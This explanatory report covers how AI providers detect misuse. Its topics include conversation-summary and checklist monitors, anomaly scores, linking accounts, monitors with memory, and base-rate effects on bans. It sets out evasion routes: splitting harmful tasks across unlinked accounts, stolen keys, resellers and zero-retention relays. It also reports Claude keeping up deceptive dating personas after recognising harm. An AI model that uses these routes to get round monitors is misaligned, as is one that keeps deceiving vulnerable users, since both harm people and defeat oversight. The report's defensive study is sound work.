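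A model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words), noting what the user seemed to want and what happened as a result. These summaries are short enough for a model to read hundreds in a single request, usually all from one user. It then writes a report on the different kinds of activity and any harm they might do. The report cites particular interactions so that staff can check it, and a harm rating helps them decide which reports to read first.

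The model has a list of harms to look for, but it is also instructed to flag anything else that is clearly harmful. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list did not explicitly cover, so the method can find harms outside its list. It may not have caught a real criminal this way, though. Sumers and colleagues write that, apart from known testers, the most harmful behaviour they had seen was a limited amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces, so the people trying to buy the ingredients were presumably testers. Anthropic had already foreseen the risk of spam. According to its *Building safeguards for Claude*, tests before the launch had shown that the computer-use tool could help spammers, so the company had built new detection methods.

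Human raters judged 96 per cent of the first-stage summaries accurate enough to decide whether there was harm, and 98 per cent complete enough. The team also measured the precision and recall of the harm ratings against human judgement, but published neither figure. In a separate test of monitors on computer-use tasks, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) found that hierarchical summarisation raised success rates, which typically lay between 65 and 85 per cent.

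A summary can also leave out the detail that matters most. In the invented holiday-flat example, a misspelt column heading gave the fraudsters away. A model asked to summarise their work would probably write only that the user wanted advertisements for holiday flats.

*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a checklist for each user instead of a summary. Experts first break each kind of attack into its parts. Phishing, for example, might need a fake login page, an email and somewhere to host the page. A model then notes which parts each of the user's sessions has produced, and the system flags the user once the list contains enough parts of any one attack. A part stays on the list however many innocent sessions follow. In tests, this caught 75.0 per cent of attacks, compared with 44.6 per cent for a model that judged each session alone. But Isak and Dressman say that the system can find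 only attacks that an expert has broken down beforehand, so for new kinds of campaign it is no improvement on a classifier.

### Unusual is not malicious

All these methods could miss one person doing something that nobody has listed and that doesn't look clearly harmful. Anomaly detection is meant to find such people. The software builds a model of normal activity and gives each new observation an anomaly score, which measures how far it is from normal. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of research on computer logs, describes the usual steps: dividing the log into sessions or time windows, converting each one into a form that software can compare, and computing a score.

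Suppose an account sends an average of 40 requests a day, usually varying by about 10, and one day it sends 90. The score is (90 − 40) / 10 = 5, or five times the usual variation. A provider that investigates scores above 4 would look at this account without knowing what kind of misuse it might find.

Software that looks for unusual activity might find a hacker, but it is more likely to find a harmless user, such as a student rushing to finish a thesis. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson made the classic version of this objection in *Outside the Closed World*, a 2010 paper about detecting break-ins on computer networks. They argued that machine learning is much better at finding things that resemble past examples than things that don't. An anomaly detector can show that something is unusual, but not whether it is an attack, which is what the person on duty needs to know. Normal network traffic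 also varies so much that harmless anomalies turn up all the time.

People probably use chatbots in even more varied ways than they use networks. *LeakSealer* (2025) describes a system that groups a model's past queries and picks out the unusual ones, but it warns that these are "not always attacks". They may just be uses that the model's designers did not plan.

Having a language model review the odd cases may not solve the problem. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) tested several models on system logs and examined 19 false alarms that many of them shared. In 18 of these, the models had relied heavily on the names of files, programs or tasks. One model flagged scripts with "non-standard" names. Another treated a scheduled task called clear_logs as the strongest evidence of an attack, though an honest administrator might use the same name.

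Anomaly detection can also miss malicious users. The invented cousins who defrauded pet owners sent a few polite requests about a vet's bill, so their anomaly score would have been close to zero. Anomaly scores are probably most useful for choosing which few accounts a person should review when nothing else distinguishes them.

### Linking accounts that act together

Some campaigns can be detected only by comparing accounts, because each account looks ordinary on its own. Social networks faced this problem years before AI companies did. CopyCatch, a system from 2013, searched for groups of Facebook users who had liked the same pages at around the same times. One person liking a bakery's page is unremarkable, but if 200 people like the same 30 pages within the same few hours, somebody is probably paying them. SynchroTrap, from 2014, grouped accounts whose actions kept coinciding over a longer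 period. Neither system needed a description of the campaign's purpose.

An AI company can look for links between accounts, such as shared infrastructure (a network address or payment card, for example), near-identical prompts, and synchronised timing. In this invented example, a company compares five accounts, A to E.

| Pair | Same network address | Same prompt template | Active at the same times |
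|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Yes | No | No |
| B and C | No | Yes | No |
| C and D | No | Yes | Yes |
| D and E | Yes | No | Yes |
| C and E | No | No | Yes |

The other five pairs have nothing in common. To judge timing, the provider divides the week into 1,008 ten-minute slots. C and D were each active in 20 slots and shared 16 of them. If they had chosen their slots at random, they would have shared about 0.4 on average (20 × 20 / 1,008). People don't work at random times, so it is fairer to assume that both keep the same 40-hour week, which has 240 slots. They would then have shared about 1.7 on average (20 × 20 / 240), still far below 16.

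If the provider accepts any single link, the accounts form a chain from A to E and it suspects all five. But A and B belong to students in the same library, and B and C both copied a popular CV template from a website. If the provider requires two kinds of link, it joins only C to D and D to E, which leaves the students out. Investigators then read what C, D and E wrote and find hundreds of hotel reviews. The links show that these three accounts belong together, but their users could be selling fake reviews, or they could be travel agency staff who summarise guests' comments every morning.

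With millions of accounts, software has to find these groups. According to *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026), researchers who study social networks typically look for groups with the highest modularity, meaning that accounts have many more links inside their group than they would by chance.

Single links are weak evidence on AI services too. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) analysed WildChat, a public collection of millions of chatbot conversations. The later months of the data contain huge spikes of prompts with identical templates, for tasks like translation and extracting names from text. The paper also removed 3,099 network addresses that probably belonged to shared networks. These addresses accounted for 677,000 conversations.

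Social networks also have an advantage over AI companies, because accounts paid to promote the same page all have to visit it and leave a trace there. On an AI service, two accounts can work for the same boss for a year without interacting with anything in common.

*The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) tested how much a provider can learn from prompts alone when an actor has hidden the other links between accounts. Khilar planted campaigns in real WildChat traffic, each trying to copy a model's abilities by collecting its answers through 50 accounts that were no busier than a typical user. Khilar fixed the design of the test, then ran it once on 17 weeks of data not used to develop it. The detectors looked for groups of accounts whose topics shifted in the same direction. They caught the simplest campaigns in 86 to 100 per cent of weeks, with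 false alarms in about 2 per cent. In earlier weeks, detectors that judged one account at a time had caught almost none.

Khilar's main finding is that ordinary users also coordinate. A homework deadline sends hundreds of students to the same problems, and a company's scripts send the same template from several accounts. A detector can find a campaign only if the campaign stands out more than that week's most coordinated innocent group. Suppose that in one week out of ten, an innocent group behaves exactly like the campaign. If the detector is allowed false alarms in only 1 per cent of weeks, it can flag at most one in ten of these groups. Because it can't tell them from the campaign, it will also catch the campaign at most one time in ten. Better software can't raise that limit without another kind of information.

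Khilar simulated an innocent team running a standard maths test from three or ten accounts. One detector flagged the team in about 80 per cent of weeks, as often as it flagged the real campaigns.

The good detection rates also depended on the planted accounts making up 14 to 50 per cent of the traffic in each sample. When their share was 2.5 per cent or less, Khilar found no detector that both caught campaigns and kept false alarms low. Fifty accounts among 100,000 would be a much smaller share, 0.05 per cent.

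Account linking works much better when an investigator already knows some of a campaign's accounts. When Khilar gave the software 30 per cent of a campaign's accounts, along with the campaign's size, it recovered at least 96 per cent of the full set. Khilar also cites the largest copying campaign that Anthropic has reported, by number of exchanges with the model. It used more than 3,500 accounts, which Anthropic could link because they all sent the same fixed prompt. For previously unknown actors, account linking is therefore probably more useful for finding further accounts from a first lead than for producing that lead.

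### Planting campaigns to measure recall

No provider has published its recall on kinds of campaign that were new to its systems. The closest substitutes are tests in which researchers know the right answers because they labelled or planted the misuse themselves.

| Test | Misuse | Innocent traffic | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfano and colleagues | Labelled hacking conversations, real and simulated | From the same sources | 93.1% of harmful chunks | 5.4% of conversations |
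| Isak and Dressman | Simulated attacks, phishing and a petrol bomb | Public chats and failed attacks | 75.0% of attacks | Rate not given, about 95% of flags were correct |
| Brown and colleagues | 50 simulated hacking tasks | Coding and web tasks, 100 for each harmful conversation | 65.8% of campaigns | 1.5% of conversations |
| Khilar | 50 accounts copying a model | Public chats, up to 469 accounts | 86–100% of weeks | About 2% of samples |

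These percentages can't be ranked, because one is a share of pieces of conversations, another of campaigns and a third of weeks. Only Khilar's detectors worked without a description of harmful requests, and even they came from a researcher who had one kind of campaign in mind. The experiment also shows that expectations in this field are unreliable, since 74 of the 184 predictions Khilar wrote down before running the tests were wrong.

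A provider could do better by planting campaigns on its own service. One team would invent them and run them through ordinary-looking accounts without telling the investigators, stopping before any message or attack reached a real target. To test whether a classifier can detect new kinds of misuse, the provider could train it without examples of one kind and then plant campaigns of that kind. It should also plant innocent groups that resemble campaigns, such as a company testing the model from ten accounts. After a few months, the provider would check how many campaigns its investigators had found and at what stage, and how many of the innocent groups they had banned.

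A small number of campaigns gives only a rough estimate of recall. If the investigators found 12 out of 40, measured recall would be 30 per cent, but true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 45 per cent. Forty near-copies of one campaign would be much weaker evidence than 40 different ones. Khilar had the same problem with false alarms. One detector raised none in 960 samples of traffic, but the samples came from only 24 weeks, so the true rate could still have been as high as 12 per cent.

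A team can plant only campaigns it can think of, and its members know more about the company's defences than most attackers do, so the result would be an estimate only for the kind of campaign such a team would invent. That would still be much more than the public has now, and a provider could repeat the test each year to track its own progress.

### Ranking leads when there is no victim

Software that looks for new campaigns produces more leads than investigators can follow, so someone has to rank them. The police can start with the crime that has done the most damage, but a provider that wants to act before any damage is done needs another criterion.

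Guru and colleagues developed a risk score while studying 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The score runs from 0 to 100 and adds three components: the threat the actor poses, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential impact. Traditional formulas for cyber risk instead multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, which makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, because an attack that lacks any one of them fails.

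These invented cases show the difference. Each component gets up to 10 points, and both totals are converted to a scale of 0 to 100.

| Case | Threat | Model's help | Impact | Added | Multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacker with working malware and no known victim | 8 | 9 | 0 | 57 | 0 |
| Beginner who makes a self-spreading exploit by accident | 0 | 9 | 6 | 50 | 0 |
| Small-time criminal with a few victims | 4 | 4 | 4 | 40 | 6 |

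Addition puts the hacker at the top of the list, which is what a provider needs if it wants to act early, whereas multiplication keeps the hacker at the bottom until somebody gets hurt. But addition also ranks the beginner, who means no harm, above the criminal. Guru and colleagues accept this because they want to know when the model has helped somebody make something dangerous, whatever the person intended. They say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed. It would be a bad basis for deciding whom to ban.

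They also found that an actor's technical skill and the number of different techniques it used, which investigators often look at, are poor guides to risk. Skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score, and the number of techniques had a correlation of 0.27 with the score, so each accounts for less than 8 per cent of the variation. The typical account used 16 techniques. GTG-1002, the Chinese espionage group, got the maximum score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more than 30.

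All 832 accounts had already come to Anthropic's attention, and Guru and colleagues chose them because there was enough detail to analyse. The correlations might be different among accounts that nobody has noticed yet. Investigators can use a score like this to rank the leads they already have, but not to find new ones.

The best marker of a high-risk account was lateral movement, which means using a foothold in a network to reach other machines. The 54 accounts that used Claude for this had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts. Part of that gap may exist because the scoring gives such techniques a lot of weight. Lateral movement also appears late, after the attacker has broken in. Before a break-in, attackers mostly build tools, and 69 per cent of the accounts had used Claude for that. But this preparation was about as common among the lowest-risk accounts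 as among the highest-risk ones, so it does little to help investigators decide whom to look at first.

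## What detection misses when work is divided or hidden

Risk scores like these rank accounts, but a provider can also judge a single message, a conversation, an organisation, a network of accounts or, with other companies' help, what one actor does on several services. This choice affects what the provider can detect. Suppose a monitor gives every request a suspicion score out of 10 and alerts an investigator when the scores in one history add up to more than 20. Six requests that score 4 each total 24, which triggers an alert if they share a history. If they are split evenly between two accounts that the provider has not linked, each account totals only 12 and there is no alert. A shared history can also cause a false alarm. If ten honest strangers share an account and each asks one question that scores 3, the total is 30 and the monitor alerts an investigator.

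| Unit | What it can reveal | What can still look ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Message | An openly malicious request | One step of a longer job |
| Conversation | A goal that emerges over several steps | A deception that takes place outside the chat |
| Account | A pattern over weeks, or one revealing document among routine ones | One actor's work spread over several accounts |
| Organisation | Colleagues working on parts of one project | An actor who registers many one-person organisations |
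| Network of accounts | Shared prompts, payment details or infrastructure | Small groups with nothing visible in common |
| Several providers | Tasks that one actor gives to different models | Work on the actor's own machines |

Larger units are not always better. They require the provider to keep more data, and they mix in more innocent activity.

### Cases in which the pieces looked ordinary

A China-based app studio built more than 20 dating apps and had Claude play most of the people on them, while advertising the service as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 invented personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play or companion app. They told the personas never to admit they were automated, but an honest role-play app might do the same. The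 deception depended on what the apps had told their users, and the studio profited by selling them more messages. According to Anthropic, neither was visible in any exchange.

In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, for instance when a user disclosed a serious illness, but stayed in character. The volume of messages wasn't suspicious in itself, because a popular companion app would also produce millions. The accounts looked more suspicious than the conversations, because the studio reached Claude through resellers and many throwaway organisations. Anthropic says it often disrupts accounts like these through its general enforcement against account abuse.

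The account was a more useful unit to examine for the procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau. The individual requests looked mundane, and the emails to suppliers disguised who would receive the goods. But the user also had Claude write a director briefings that openly described the purchases as a way around European trade controls. One of those briefings would probably have been enough to start an investigation. A monitor that read a small random sample of the account's messages could easily have missed them all.

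The Iranian actor who built spyware and fake login pages used free accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single user. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests. Anthropic reports that its safeguards performed less consistently when the actor broke the work into smaller tasks that looked like normal web development. It gives no figure for those tasks, so outsiders can't tell how large the drop was. A monitor with a record of these refusals could have scrutinised the later tasks more closely, provided it had linked them to the same person.

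In Bangladesh, the fake-news operator produced at least 1,500 headlines in about 100 batches of 15. If the operator spread them evenly over the 29 accounts, each account handled only three or four batches. A small newsroom could produce that many Bengali headlines, but identical requests from 29 accounts for exactly 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image prompts are hard to explain as a coincidence.

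Combining accounts can also make an actor look more innocent. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a small Russian team developing software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the accounts contained only ordinary freelance work, so averaging across all nine would have made the team look fairly harmless.

### Monitors with a memory

Most safety monitors check one conversation at a time, and some check only one message at a time. Researchers have tested monitors that also use earlier messages, a user's earlier conversations or similar requests from other accounts.

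Pramod and colleagues studied conversations in which a user splits a harmful task into three to thirteen harmless-looking requests. A language model generated 582 of these conversations and 583 innocent ones. Each monitor could flag at most 10 per cent of the innocent conversations. Within that limit, a monitor that saw only the AI agent's current message caught 78 per cent of the harmful conversations, while one that also saw everything before it caught 96 per cent.

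Those figures count a flag anywhere in the conversation, even after the damage is done. Pramod and colleagues therefore also measured timing, giving credit only if the first flag fell between the agent's first harmful commitment and the moment it carried out the user's goal, typically about ten messages. The monitor that read the whole conversation did this in 17 per cent of cases, and the best monitor in 50 per cent. Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm.

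Early flags may help a provider stop a campaign before anyone gets hurt, but they rest on thinner evidence. Pramod and colleagues examined 21 early flags and found one raised before the conversation contained anything harmful. Most of the models they tested as monitors also flagged between 28 and 48 per cent of conversations in which the agent refused the first harmful step. The benchmark counts these flags as false alarms because no harm follows. An investigator might prefer to see these conversations, since the user still asked for something harmful, such as malware.

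*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) describes a test for detecting harmful tasks spread over several conversations. The test takes dangerous questions that safety-trained models refuse and breaks them into smaller ones. Monitors must distinguish these pieces from pieces of related questions that models readily answer. A monitor's score is the chance that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is guessing. An off-the-shelf safety classifier that judged one prompt at a time scored 0.60, and training it on examples of the same attack raised its score to 0.76.

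The researchers then stored up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and had a model reread the list whenever the user sent another request. With this memory, the trained classifier improved only from 0.76 to 0.79, but a larger general-purpose model improved from 0.71 to 0.86. Storing the evidence apparently helps most when the model that reads it is good at combining it.

Harmful requests are harder to detect when they are mixed with many ordinary ones. A simpler monitor that read only a user's latest requests worked well when about half of them were harmful, but failed when most were harmless. Storing the most suspicious prompts worked better, but Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues found that false alarms could still rise significantly. *TwinGate* (2026), which describes a monitor for mixed traffic without user identities, reports that a baseline with a sliding window of recent requests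 had a false positive rate above 10 per cent, which would make it unusable in practice. The per-user checklist from Isak and Dressman has an advantage here because its alert shows how many parts of a particular attack the user has collected, so a person can check whether the parts belong together.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues studied detection across accounts, first measuring how well a standard monitor does when it reads each conversation separately. At modest false positive rates, it caught nearly all hacking campaigns that stayed in one conversation, but only about 20 per cent of those spread over several. It typically caught the single-conversation campaigns around the time the attacker gained access to the target, while those spread over several conversations could get through almost the whole attack undetected.

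Their clustering monitor compares each new request with similar ones from other accounts. When set to catch 85 per cent of campaigns, it wrongly refused something in 4.3 per cent of innocent conversations, compared with 9.0 per cent for the standard monitor. By one measure, the slowest detections came after 25 harmful steps instead of 37, but an attacker can still do a lot of damage in 25 steps.

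| Study | How the actor divided the work | Without memory | With memory | False alarms | Cost of memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pramod and colleagues | Within one conversation | 78% caught | 96% caught | Up to 10% of innocent conversations | A model rereads the conversation at every message |
| Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues | Over one user's conversations | Score of 0.71 | Score of 0.86 | Rise as ordinary requests dilute the evidence | Up to 30 stored prompts per user, one extra model call per request |
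| Brown, Bhargav and colleagues | Over several accounts | 85% caught | 85% caught | 9.0% without memory, 4.3% with it | Stored requests from many users, almost no delay for 99% of requests |

Six people who could see all the clustering monitor's scores then spent two months attacking it. They found weaknesses, which the researchers used to improve it. The monitor caught ordinary attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards, because the attackers reused variants of the same attempt across accounts. It flagged harmful requests more often as related activity built up across sessions, but not as a single conversation grew longer. This kind of monitor therefore gets more evidence about a persistent actor and very little about someone who needs only a few requests.

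Very long sessions cause a separate problem, because a monitor that checks continuously has many chances to be wrong. If each check has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false alarm, a session with 1,000 independent checks has roughly a 10 per cent chance of at least one. Alfano and colleagues tested their probe on 3,217 innocent sessions, some about a million tokens long, and found that it flagged more of them than classifiers that judged a whole session at once. In another test, the probe cut the estimated share of attacks that succeeded without a flag from 8.27 to 0.56 per cent, but it still missed at least one successful attack in 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour.

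Every monitor that tracks past requests depends on knowing, or guessing, which requests belong together. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that if a provider can't link several accounts, no analysis of its records can show whether one person is combining all the answers or several strangers are each using their own, because the records look the same in both cases. In tests on 91 tasks, each of ten policies either failed to stop the attacks or blocked too many innocent requests, meaning more than 1 per cent of those seeking the same kinds of help as the attacks, or more than 0.5 per cent of unrelated ones.

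This result covers the worst case, in which the accounts have nothing in common that a provider could notice. Real actors are often less thorough, as the Bangladeshi operator's fixed batches show. Still, the result means that a better model for reading conversations can't solve the whole problem. Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs other evidence or controls, such as reliable identity checks or a cost for opening new accounts.

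### Stolen keys and resellers

A stolen API key hides the thief behind the customer who owns it, and also gives the thief free computing and something to resell. One member of the ShinyHunters collective used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. In spring 2026, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys for a month to target 42 organisations connected with European politics, and broke into at least 14 of them. Anthropic reports that the hacktivist took about 140,000 records from a campaign management platform, including people's political opinions. The keys in these cases came from customers' systems, not from a breach of Anthropic's own.

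The requests still reached Claude, so a classifier could flag them. But an investigator who looked up the account would find an established company with a payment history, and might mistake the activity for the company's own security testing. The hacktivist's requests were also mixed with the owners' legitimate ones.

A thief's use of a stolen key can stand out against the owner's usual activity. Anomaly detectors usually struggle because people use chatbots in so many ways, but if a business has used a key for months, its past use shows what is normal for that key. If a shop has only used its key to answer questions about deliveries, a switch to probing political parties' websites is obvious. The owner may also notice the bill. Anthropic doesn't disclose what exposed either campaign, and their length suggests that nothing exposed them quickly. Once someone notices, replacing the key stops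 the thief without banning the customer.

Resellers hide their customers behind their own accounts, so an account is too large a unit for detecting one malicious customer. Anthropic found one relay that served more than a dozen unrelated customers and exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. One customer had Claude draft a complete grant application, in about an hour, for research on the family of viruses that includes smallpox. Claude's classifiers did not block it, because the proposal focused on weakening the virus.

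A monitor that stored this account's most suspicious prompts would have combined prompts from a dozen unrelated people. A better clue was that the account's operator logged in through the same proxies (intermediate servers that hide a user's location) as a group of accounts Anthropic had already banned. A provider can therefore find an unknown customer through a reseller it already knows about, although it may not learn who the customer is.

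Anthropic describes a Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking reseller group that offered cheap access to Claude but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model. The group also stole the customers' Anthropic login details to sell to other resellers. Malicious users could then end up using the victims' accounts.

A provider can also receive requests through hidden relays from people who never chose to use its service. Over ten days, the Chinese AI company Moonshot secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude. According to Anthropic, the customers thought they were using Moonshot's model, Kimi. One customer, who Anthropic believes had links to the Chinese military, supplied data from hundreds of cameras and asked whether a person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. Anthropic would have had no reason to look for this user, who had no Anthropic account.

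### Zero data retention and local models

Under zero data retention, the provider can still check a request as it arrives but cannot review past requests. The blocked grant application linked to a military institute was for research on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus. Anthropic discovered that such a request would normally have gone through a platform serving dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform used a zero-retention service to hide what the researchers asked.

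Investigators could still learn a good deal from the accounts that the platform's developers used for their own work with Claude, which were outside the zero-retention service. In those accounts, the developers discussed academic researchers as customers who were sensitive to being blocked, and had Claude write code that sent sensitive requests to more permissive models. After Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, the researchers continued to reach Claude through partners with zero retention.

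Anthropic concludes that a provider can't safely offer advanced biology without at least basic data retention. The case gives this some support, because although the classifier worked without stored conversations, a monitor that builds up evidence over weeks could not have. The case also shows that investigators can sometimes get far without the conversations they most want to read, but only if the people who run the service are less careful than its users, which investigators can't count on.

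When an actor runs an open model on a private machine, a provider sees nothing unless the actor also uses a commercial model. The Chinese researcher who developed software for attacking air defences used both kinds of model. Claude helped to build about 16 modules over 12 versions, and the researcher connected the software to a model on an internal network. Anthropic could see the design work and noticed when the default scenario changed to 12 targets in Taiwan, but it could not see what the private model was doing.

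The benchmark by Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much actors can do without a commercial model. The researchers wanted questions that were dangerous enough for a safety-trained model to refuse and too hard for weak open models. Of the 1,227 questions that met the first condition, only 50 biology questions and some cybersecurity questions met the second, mostly because the weak models got the others right too often. Multiple-choice questions are much easier than real projects, and some of the correct answers were probably lucky guesses. But for many of the excluded questions, an actor would have had little reason to ask a commercial model, where the provider could see the request, and open models have improved since.

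### What volume gives away

Distillation means training one AI model on another's answers. It is a standard technique when the original model's owner agrees. Anthropic's rules forbid other companies from covertly distilling Claude, but Anthropic has reported new campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. Unlike a small, careful operation, these campaigns have to send an enormous number of questions to copy the model.

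| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts | Rough average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak | 860 at the peak |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 | 6 during the ten-day relay |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Not given | Unknown |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 273 over ten days | 280 in one part of the campaign |
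| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | 13 |

A huge campaign can consist of unremarkable accounts. At its peak, Alibaba's campaign sent nearly 3 million requests a day, or about 860 per account, which is a lot for a person but normal for a company's software. Moonshot's relay averaged about six requests per account per day, fewer than many office workers send, so a per-account usage limit would hardly have affected it. These averages are only a guide because they assume that every account was active every day.

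Anthropic found these campaigns by comparing accounts. It says it uses metadata (information about accounts and connections, such as network addresses) and signs of irregular activity to find the proxy networks. It then tries to trace each network to one organisation so that it can ban the accounts together. Campaigns with more accounts are easier to detect because each extra account is another chance for the operator to reuse an address, a payment method or a prompt.

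Finding a network of accounts doesn't always reveal who is using it. Some accounts in Alibaba's second pool had also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, apparently because the same proxy services work for several companies. If Anthropic had attributed all the traffic to the first customer it recognised, it would have overcounted Alibaba's requests and missed those from the other two companies.

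Small campaigns leave much less evidence of this kind. If each of the Bangladeshi operator's 100 batches took ten requests, the whole operation used about 1,000 requests, as many as Alibaba's accounts sent in half a minute at their peak.

Small actors leave network traces mostly when they have a restriction to get around. They may need a reseller because they live in a country where the provider doesn't offer its service, or many accounts because the usage on free ones runs out. Anthropic banned the two researchers who worked on venoms and toxins because they were using Claude from unsupported regions. Someone with the same project in a supported country would not have broken that rule, so Anthropic would have had to judge the research itself.

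An actor in a supported country who needs one account for a few evenings and pays with a valid card has no reason to leave any of these traces. The two cousins who defrauded pet owners fit that description.

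## How many innocent users are caught for each real offender?

To catch people like the two cousins, a provider would have to flag accounts on weaker evidence, which would also match more innocent people. How many innocent people it flags for each offender depends mostly on how rare offenders are.

### Looking for 100 accounts among 10 million

Precision, the share of flagged accounts that are malicious, follows from the base rate *b*, the recall *r* and the false positive rate *f*:

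precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The fraction divides the share of all accounts that are malicious and flagged by that share plus the share that are innocent and flagged.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts and 100 of them are malicious, a base rate of 1 in 100,000. A detector that flags 90 per cent of the malicious accounts and 0.1 per cent of the innocent ones would catch 90 offenders and about 10,000 innocent users. Its precision would be 90 / 10,090, or just under 1 per cent, with about 111 innocent users flagged for each offender.

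Better recall would hardly improve precision. A detector that caught all 100 offenders would still have a precision of only 1 per cent, whereas one with a tenth of the false alarms would reach 8 per cent. For a flagged account to be as likely malicious as innocent, the detector could flag only 90 innocent users, or about 9 in every million. By comparison, the clustering monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues tested on divided hacking campaigns wrongly refused something in about 1.5 per cent of innocent conversations. That rate is more than 1,000 times as high, although it counts conversations rather than accounts.

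The analysis goes back to *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999), which applied it to software that looks for break-ins on computer networks. Axelsson imagined a small office whose computers write a million log records a day, 20 of which come from two attempted intrusions. If a detector recognised all 20 and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms would be genuine. With a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2 per cent would be genuine. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness more than the detection rate does, and thought that a security officer who kept finding nothing would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

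Axelsson's probabilities were assumptions, and so is the figure of 100 malicious accounts in 10 million. Providers don't know the real number. The 832 accounts that Guru and colleagues studied were a subset of the hackers' accounts that Anthropic had investigated and banned in a year, so they give only a lower limit for one kind of misuse on one service.

The base rate also differs greatly between offences. Suppose 5 per cent of the 10 million accounts break a rule about which countries may use the service, and a detector for this has the same recall and false positive rate as before. It flags 450,000 offenders and 9,500 innocent users, a precision of 98 per cent. Now suppose the original detector looks for weapons developers, and the provider bans everyone flagged by either detector. Nearly all the bans would be for breaking the country rule, so the provider could truthfully say that about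 96 per cent of its bans were correct, even though 99 in 100 of the people it banned as weapons developers were innocent.

Investigators can improve precision by searching where offenders are more common. If they could pick out 10,000 accounts that included 50 of the 100 offenders, the original detector would flag 45 offenders and about 10 innocent users, a precision of 82 per cent. But they would miss the other 50 offenders. All the false alarms would also fall on those 10,000 people, who might have been selected because of their country or employer.

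### A second review

Providers can usually check a detector's flags before acting on them. Suppose a person or a stronger model reviews all 10,090 flagged accounts, confirms 90 per cent of the offenders and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the innocent users. That leaves 81 offenders and about 100 innocent users, a precision of 45 per cent. The review would also wrongly clear nine offenders. At 15 minutes an account, it would take one person more than a year.

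This calculation assumes that errors at the two stages are independent, which they probably aren't. The innocent users who reach the reviewer are those who already looked malicious to the detector, and the features that caused the false flag may also mislead the reviewer.

Suppose 9,000 of the 10,000 innocent users were flagged because of an accident of wording, while the other 1,000 do work that resembles an attack, such as penetration testing. The reviewer wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the first group (90 people) but 30 per cent of the second (300 people). There are now 390 innocent users for 81 offenders, and precision falls to 17 per cent. A provider that had measured its reviewers' error rate on ordinary accounts would have expected higher precision.

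When the detector and the reviewer share the same mistakes, recall can also look better than it is. The offenders who reach the reviewer are the ones the detector found easiest to recognise, so the reviewer may confirm nearly all of them. The provider would then see a high confirmation rate that leaves out every offender the detector missed.

The second stage helps most when the reviewer uses information the classifier didn't have, rather than rereading the same prompt. For example, checking whether a penetration tester's company exists, or whether the account shares a payment card with banned accounts, can reveal mistakes that the prompt alone would not.

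A provider can also wait for more evidence. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* addresses the same problem as Axelsson, that acting on every alarm is expensive because so many are false, but ignoring alarms makes the system pointless. It proposes waiting-time policies for responding to alarms. In the example of 10 million accounts, requiring a second alarm from the same detector a week later would leave 81 offenders and only 10 innocent users if the two alarms were independent. Again, they probably wouldn't be, because a toxicologist who set off the detector this week will be asking about toxins next week too. Waiting also gives a real attacker another week, and some of the hackers in the published cases needed only hours.

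### Bans, appeals and reversals

Anthropic has published the number of bans, appeals and reversals for several six-month periods. Its *Platform Security* (2025) has the figures for late 2024. The numbers of appeals and reversals for late 2025 come from No AI Lockout, a campaign site for people who have lost their accounts, which took the numbers from Anthropic's page.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Share of appeals that succeeded | Reversals per 1,000 bans |
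|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 1.4 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 1.4 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 1.2 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 3.7 |

Between the last two periods, the number of bans rose almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or become more willing to admit them. A change in the kind of account it banned could also explain the higher success rate of appeals.

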